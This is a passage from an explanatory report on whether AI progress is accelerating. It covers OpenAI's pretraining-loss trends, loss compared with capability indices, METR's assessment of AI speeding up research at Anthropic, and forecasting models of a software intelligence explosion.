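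The choice makes a large difference. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. From 0.76, reaching the middle of that range would take

- 5 months at 0.156 a year
- 17 months at 0.05 a year
- 38 months at 0.022 a year

If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be evidence against the single-backlog explanation, but it would also suggest that pretraining progress comes in bursts, which a straight line describes poorly.

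Anthropic's loss curve offers a partial check, because gw's account of delays applies only to OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. The pattern fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which progress sped up somewhat across the industry and a backlog at OpenAI made the change look larger there.

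### Whether the break is a measurement artefact

Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the company's measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. With a small sample, a model's score can depend on whether its training happened to include similar programs.

Another possible problem is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its graph may not correct for the change. Suppose a passage takes 100 tokens with the old tokenizer and 95 with the new one. A model with an average error of 0.91 per old token has a total error of 91. A second model that predicts the passage equally well with the new tokenizer has the same total error spread over 95 tokens, so its average error is 0.96 and it looks worse. An uncorrected change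 of this kind would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and make the flat stretch look flatter. It could not produce the steep fall of 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

Ord also criticises the choice of test data. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared 19 open-weight reasoning models on ordinary web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the results hardly changed with the kind used. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't settle the question for OpenAI, which may have changed its mix of training data more abruptly than other companies did. Anthropic's curve doesn't settle it either, because Anthropic also measures loss on its own code.

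OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing the same models' losses on text other than code. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Such a graph would help show how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Even if the measurements are sound, a model's loss is a poor guide to what it can do after the rest of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He compared loss with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models, and Epoch AI's own index gives nearly the same scores:

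| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the AECI. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either, yet it scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also have about the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

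RL explains most of the difference. OpenAI measures the loss of the base model, which has only been pretrained, so later training can't affect the figure. o1 and o3 became reasoning models through large-scale RL, while GPT-4.5 was a larger model without that training. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. By reasoning at length, a model can answer correctly far more often with the same knowledge, without getting any better at predicting the next token of code written by others.

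The table allows a rough comparison of the two routes. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o and its loss was 0.028 lower, or about 0.0028 per point. At that rate, the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 would have required loss to fall by about 0.06, which would take almost three years at OpenAI's pace before 2026. OpenAI achieved the gain in 11 months through RL and longer reasoning. However, the rate comes from a single pair of models and does not hold in general. It implies that the 0.12 fall in loss in nine months of 2026 would produce a gain of about 40 points, but the best ECI score rose by only about 20 in the year to November.

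Ivanov made a broader estimate by fitting a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best public-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. The share was probably higher at OpenAI between 2023 and 2025, when loss barely changed and scores kept rising.

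Loss is also an imperfect proxy for capability because, as Kaplan notes, developers can change the figure through the way they arrange training or format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, but it could still be as capable as any other model. During the years OpenAI's record covers, companies had little reason to distort their loss figures because they kept them private, but that could change if agreements depend on those figures.

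### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Unlike the loss, the ECI reflects all of a model's training. Its scale has no natural unit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and the other scores depend on how models compare across benchmarks. A ten-point gain at one level may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain at another.

According to Epoch AI's analysis of the index, the best score began growing about 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, began growing 40% faster in October of that year. Both changes came around the time companies turned to reasoning models and more RL.

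In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data aren't enough to establish a precise rate of growth.

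The three measures that showed acceleration all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and RL works best. The fourth, based on the WeirdML test, showed none. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on those conditions. The researchers had only about a year of earlier WeirdML results, so they could have missed a change. Still, the pattern suggests that forecasters should not assume the 2024 acceleration applies to every kind of work.

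The acceleration in 2024 may not have been industry-wide. The blogger nostalgebraist separated the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and found that it came from OpenAI. Anthropic's best scores kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their growth also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, so the leading edge did not double its speed twice. Anthropic took the lead partly because its earlier pace had been slightly higher. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began using large-scale RL later. A rival explanation is that AI coding agents had begun to speed up Anthropic's research.

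If the speed-up came from large-scale RL, the pace would be faster but steady, because a company can adopt large-scale RL only once. The pace could keep rising if the speed-up came from AI agents, whose help could grow as they improve. The index can't yet distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only one break at each company and includes few models after Anthropic's break.

The best score has risen at a fairly even pace since the break. It rose about 17 points a year from 130 in June 2024 to 154 in November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro. It then rose 20 points in the next year, to Claude Fable 5.2's 174. Bogaart and colleagues report that this score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but a few high scores are not enough to establish a new trend.

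### Why the indices did not break when the loss did

OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, shows a break in its trend at that time. A lower loss should make a model more capable. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the mismatch in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll describes. METR presents such notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its reports.

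Their idea is that a model's score depends on how well the base model predicts each token, which the loss measures, and on how effectively the finished model uses many tokens to solve a problem. The ECI and the MCI reward both abilities because they let models write as much as is useful. The share of improvement that came from each ability in OpenAI's models varied over time.

Suppose a company's index score rises by 15 points in each of two years. In the first year, 1 point comes from lower loss and 14 from better use of long reasoning. In the second, 10 come from lower loss and 5 from better use of long reasoning. The record of training loss would then show a sharp change between the two years, even though the index rose at a steady rate.

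This explanation fits what OpenAI is known to have done. Its models' loss was nearly flat while it developed reasoning models, then fell quickly after it returned to pretraining. Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate in 2024, which is also roughly what the explanation predicts, because the second ability helps less on a test that allows few attempts and no tools. But the explanation requires one kind of progress to have slowed just as the other sped up, which would be something of a coincidence unless OpenAI moved researchers and chips from one to the other.

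METR's idea can be tested on models that have to answer without writing out any reasoning. If it is right, these models should improve little between 2023 and 2025 and sharply in 2026. If they don't improve sharply in 2026, the measurement problems that worry Ord become more likely.

The indices may also lag behind improvements in training loss. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with better pretraining gained more from the same amount of RL. A company that has just lowered its loss may need several more rounds of RL before its finished models show the full benefit. Scores could then climb faster even if the loss had stopped falling.

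## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

A training run keeps the same method from start to finish. Between runs, people look for better methods, data and tests, and this slower search has determined much of the pace of AI progress. If AI systems take over part of the search, each new model can help researchers find the next improvement sooner. In Bostrom's terms, the system adds to the effort that goes into improving it. Progress could speed up even if companies hired nobody and kept buying chips at the same rate.

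An AI company can speed up by hiring, buying more chips or adopting a new training technique, so a faster pace doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its research. Telling these causes apart requires data that companies normally keep secret, though Anthropic let METR see some of its own in 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had access for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. To date models that the public never saw, METR used the day when most of Anthropic's staff could first use them.

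*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies have given it access to their models and credit for using them. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic decided what it could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

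Outsiders can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores, but not most of METR's reasons for its view of what caused it. Seeing the redacted evidence might not settle the cause either, since METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained very uncertain.

### How much faster Anthropic's models improved

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies about 15 points a year before the change.

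That interval allows for noise in the scores under one method of analysis. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. This is probably in part because progress in OpenAI's models had already sped up in 2024, which raises the earlier pace in a combined comparison. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, so the doubling is only a best estimate. It also applies to well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

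METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. If the 80% is a share of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI assistance, instead of 1.9 times.

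Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that document.

Whether the figure is slightly under or slightly over two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company meets it if progress is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, finding it plausible that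 the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold but agreeing with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review and did not see the redacted evidence.

The finding is more credible because it surprised some of the people best placed to judge it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR is therefore unlikely to have found a doubling merely because it was looking for one.

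### Whether a late move to RL explains the speed-up

Benchmark scores alone also fit nostalgebraist's explanation that Anthropic benefited from large-scale RL about a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents were not good enough then, so nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's similar speed-up should have a different cause.

METR's data are better at ruling out another possibility, a one-off jump that raises scores once and leaves the later pace unchanged. Mowshowitz notes that this explanation doesn't fit once the graph includes unreleased models, whose scores kept climbing faster than the old trend. Among public models alone, the jump could have come with Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a class of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones.

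A jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fitted the data quite well. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was moving at about 1.5 times its old pace for much of 2026 and reached double that old pace only recently. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic credited the Mythos Preview jump to human research rather than AI assistance.

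None of this refutes nostalgebraist, who proposes a lasting change of pace rather than a jump. The finding about compute doesn't either, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without increasing the total any faster. METR's readers can't check for such a shift, though METR may have been able to, because it saw how much compute Anthropic used for each part of training.

Anthropic's pretraining loss, which RL doesn't affect, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, so RL probably isn't the whole explanation. Hiring may explain part of the rest. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes mentioned it, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

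Most plausibly, something other than AI assistance, quite possibly large-scale RL, started the acceleration in late 2025, and AI then helped sustain it. This is close to METR's own view. The 80% share is the least certain part because the reasons for it are redacted.

If RL is a large part of the cause, the faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that rapid gains from RL will slow once RL takes up a sizeable part of the compute budget, probably in 2026 or 2027.

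A change of leader can also make the whole industry appear to accelerate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote it in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a larger part of it. METR avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past, but a doubling at Anthropic therefore doesn't imply one across the industry.

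### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about how much faster its models improve as a result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, as Udinmwen (2026) also reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

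A simple calculation shows what such success rates are worth. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes every failure by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the researcher spends on average

0.5 + 3 × (1 − p) hours

The average time per task is 2.8 hours at a success rate of 23% and 2.1 hours at 46%. Doubling the success rate increases the time saved from about 0.2 hours to 0.9, because at the lower rate checking uses up most of the time that successes save.

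Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure the agents' improvement exactly. The rise understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the time, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) rightly objects that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds as much to it as one that finds something useful. OpenAI itself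 expects overall progress to rise more slowly than such measures because research has many other bottlenecks.

By November the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. dprkay estimates that spending per researcher can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable, even if OpenAI's true cost is a tenth of the list price. If part of the recent gain came from using more AI rather than better AI, that part can't continue for long unless models get cheaper.

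Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of code changes in which AI did most of the work rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person, so a company can have AI write most of its code without its models improving any faster.

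In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nonetheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here includes AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, so it doesn't imply that the systems work alone. The two statements could both be true if AI did a growing share of the work while improvements became harder to find, because its help would then keep progress steady instead of speeding it up. Kavukcuoglu may also have been thinking of newer results.

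The News International also mentions a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. That is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can spread the same improvement over more releases. The October report is better evidence about the period it covers because it used a consistent index, and it counts against the idea that every company using AI heavily must already be progressing twice as fast.

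### From faster tasks to faster progress

Speeding up one task doesn't speed up research by the same factor. The simplest reason is that researchers also do other things. Suppose coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Work that took ten hours then takes five and a half, with half an hour for coding and five hours for everything else, so the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast overall.

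Even a researcher who did everything faster would still need chips to test ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which research labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

speed of finding better methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If labour becomes four times as productive and experiment compute stays on its old path, researchers find better methods only twice as fast.

Better methods are in turn only one source of growth in effective compute, alongside larger training runs. Suppose effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and larger training runs and better methods contribute about 3.2-fold each. To double the pace, effective compute would have to grow a hundredfold. If training compute still grows 3.2-fold, better methods have to supply the other 32-fold. That takes three years' worth of the old progress in methods every year, and by Cotra's model it requires labour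 to be nine times as productive. In general, under these assumptions,

overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(labour speed-up)

| Change for researchers | Labour speed-up | Methods improve faster by | Overall progress faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding ten times as fast | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| All work four times as fast | 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| All work nine times as fast | 9 | 3 | 2 |

A tenfold speed-up in coding therefore makes overall progress only about 17% faster. The real gain could be larger, because if coding were faster, researchers would probably switch to projects that need a lot of it.

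The same model can be used to estimate from METR's results how much AI has raised the productivity of research labour. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it must have made research labour about six times as productive. If the true speed-up was 1.4-fold and AI's share was the same, a 2.7-fold increase in productivity would be enough. Cotra gives a range of four to nine for the increase needed to double the pace of progress, then raises the current figure to about ten. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI.

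Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour productivity to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. That is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, since a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applied the same standard to an earlier claim by Anthropic. A fourfold speed-up would mean that the company would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four hours in every hour. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were achieving this.

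Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate. METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May 2026 for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed to previous research showing that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Counts of code are also an unreliable measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI-written programs can be longer than necessary, and some do jobs that nobody would previously have thought worth the effort.

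If a tenfold gain in labour seems implausible, METR's result has two other possible explanations. AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR estimates, or it may save experiment compute as well as labour, a saving that Cotra's model leaves out. An agent that stops a failing training run early frees the chips for another experiment, and OpenAI's agents are best at monitoring runs. AlphaEvolve's faster training code had a similar effect at Google. If AI made both labour and experiment compute three times as productive, researchers would find better methods three times as fast, which would be enough to double overall progress in this example.

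How far the acceleration can go depends on which input runs short first. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't test the assumption behind the shortest extrapolations.

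## What forecasting models conclude about speed

To predict from a measured speed-up when highly capable AI systems will arrive, a forecaster has to assume how the pace will change as AI takes over more of the research. Models that start from the same estimate of current speed can therefore produce dates that are years apart.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Cotra's 2020 forecast used fixed trends in chips, algorithms and budgets. In 2023 Tom Davidson published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a model in which AI could change those trends by doing part of the research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes the 2023 model as covering all the inputs to AI progress, including research on chips and growing budgets, and allowing for AI that could do some research tasks but not others.

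Automation can speed up research well before AI can do every task. If AI does half of the tasks, researchers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task. At 95% the figure is 20 times as much, and at 99% it is 100 times. This assumes that people can switch to the remaining tasks and that AI does its share almost instantly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both increasing the research AI does per unit of compute and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Because research needs all the tasks, more output on the automated ones helps less and less until AI can do the others too.

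### When AI improves its own software

Davidson later concentrated on what happens after AI can do all of the research. A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count software as having doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research as much. They then assume that

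software level ∝ (cumulative research)^r

where r is the number of times software doubles whenever the total amount of research ever done doubles.

One doubling of software requires total research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But software is also twice as good by then, so AI does research twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, relative to the last, is therefore

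2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, this is 2^(−0.33), or about 0.79, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it is 2^0.43, or about 1.35, and progress slows. Suppose the first doubling takes a month:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 4.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

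With r at 1.5, the formula gives infinite progress in less than five months, which is impossible, so r has to fall at some point. With r at 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, which Eth and Davidson consider roughly comparable to the recent pace of AI progress from chips and software together.

The one-month figure is a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubled about every six months when people did the research. The chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so fully automating the research would add a great deal of labour.

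### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast cumulative research effort grew. From 2012 to 2022, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months. If cumulative research effort doubled every 12.6 months, r would be 12.6/9, or 1.4.

That is also Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson, who rely on Epoch AI's work, give image recognition the most weight. They then raise their estimate to a range of about 1 to 4, because these figures mostly leave out improvements from fine-tuning and new abilities.

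The data are poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that software progress is rarely recorded at frequent intervals, except in chess. In image recognition, research effort was measured by counting the people who had published papers in the field, regardless of how good they were. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that the plausible values for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models all range from below 1 to above 1, the value that separates acceleration from slowing.

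Davidson and Houlden's later estimate shows how much depends on judgement:

1. They start from 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
2. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
3. They raise it to 4 for fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining.
4. They lower it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer grow.
5. They lower it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get larger machines on which new methods start to work.
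6. They lower it to 1.2, because many of the easier ideas will be gone by the time AI can do all the research.

The result is just above 1. It would be about 0.6 without the doubling for more capable models, and about 2.1 without the reduction for larger machines. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress initially accelerates at about 60%.

### From r to years of progress

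Davidson and Houlden also allow for researchers who duplicate one another's work and for experiments that need compute. Their formula for the length of each doubling relative to the last is

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

where p measures how much extra research labour speeds up progress. Their median assumptions give a p of 0.3. The ratio for an r of 1.5 then rises from 0.79 to 0.93, and the ratio for an r of 0.7 falls from 1.35 to 1.09. Progress still accelerates or slows in the same cases, but much more gently.

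The forecasters also assume that full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8, and that software can then improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches a limit. They assume r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, acceleration would stop after roughly a 50-fold improvement.

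Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values and estimated about a 60% chance of at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years' worth. A "year" of progress means a year at the recent pace, including growth in chips. They assume that half of that progress came from software, so three years' worth from software alone requires software to improve six times as fast as before.

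The initial jump explains most of these two results. If software progress sped up once and then held that pace, the assumed range of 2 to 32 for the initial speed-up would give a 60% chance of a sixfold speed-up and a 17% chance of a twentyfold one. Feedback matters more for short bursts. The model gives a 40% chance of three years' progress within four months, compared with 21% at a constant pace. Anyone who accepts the initial jump should therefore expect a very fast first year, even if they reject the idea of an explosion.

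The initial speed-up is hard to estimate. The methods Davidson and Houlden tried mostly gave factors of 5 to 28, and two of the methods relied on a survey of five researchers. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these figures because weaker AI systems will probably have found some of the easy improvements before full automation.

### Whether research needs more chips for experiments

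The most direct objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the question as a number, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. Suppose the two matter equally at first, compute stays fixed and labour grows a thousandfold. Research output then grows

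- about 270-fold if σ is 2
- about 32-fold if σ is 1
- twofold if σ is 0.5

When σ is below 1, extra labour cannot raise output beyond a fixed ceiling. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think is implausible. Davidson and Houlden assume that σ equals 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

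They then measured the second input as the number of experiments that a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. Cheaper compute doesn't necessarily make such experiments cheaper. If the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the largest run grows thirtyfold, each full-size experiment costs three times as much. With this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, additional labour would be nearly useless without more experiments.

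Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

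Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same number of chips. This holds for small experiments but, as Whitfill and Wu point out, not for full-size ones, because better software lets a company get more from its largest runs and its experiments in equal proportion, so their relative size stays the same.

Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much compute. But extrapolating by a fixed factor raises the number of useful experiments only once. To sustain an explosion, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, or move towards work that needs few large experiments, such as building tools around existing models. Both seem possible, but nobody has shown that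 either would be enough.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and the compute needed to train and run models as possible bottlenecks besides experiments. Training time also matters, because if each new model takes three months to train, software can't keep doubling every month through new models alone. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs, and Davidson and Houlden found that their broad conclusion held when they included this.

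### Whether the gains depend on scale

If new methods bring large gains only because developers keep training bigger models, research with a fixed stock of chips could achieve less than past progress suggests. Davidson (2026) accepts this argument in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small because of how AI companies probably measure their progress.

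He illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the gain appears to be

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

To remove the effect of the larger run, the company should test the 2026 methods with 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is a factor of 2.5. The bias is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two models.

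A modest bias can still matter when r is close to 1. Gains compound, so they should be compared by their logarithms, and ln 2.5 is about three quarters of ln 3.3. Scaling r by that ratio would lower 1.5 to about 1.1 and 1.2 to about 0.9. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 already includes a larger reduction for the same reason, so reducing it again would count the effect twice.

Davidson's answer is most convincing for the measurements companies make privately, which he guesses happen every few months. It is less convincing for most public estimates of r, which compare methods over about a decade in which training compute grew enormously. He therefore asks companies to publish the gains they measure with compute held fixed. Publishing these would do more to settle the question than further modelling.

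### Whether good ideas become too hard to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects to the growth assumptions. He argues that long periods of accelerating growth are so unusual that anyone predicting one needs very strong evidence. A model published in 1960 extended the accelerating growth of the world's population and reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

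Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. The capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, but the research needed to sustain that pace grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

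Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, because r already includes them. It is the number of times a technology's performance doubles for each doubling of research effort. Over 43 years of Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was roughly 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but the technology improved faster than the difficulty grew. If chips had done the research themselves, and better chips had done proportionally more of it, progress would have accelerated.

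Thorstad's point that growth has to be sustained is harder to answer. An r above 1 in past data doesn't show that r will stay there for another ten or twenty doublings, and in most fields returns diminish faster than they have in software. Davidson and Houlden cite the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of software progress. Davidson and Houlden expect several orders of magnitude, but admit that their estimate of the distance to the limit involves a lot of guesswork.

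### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

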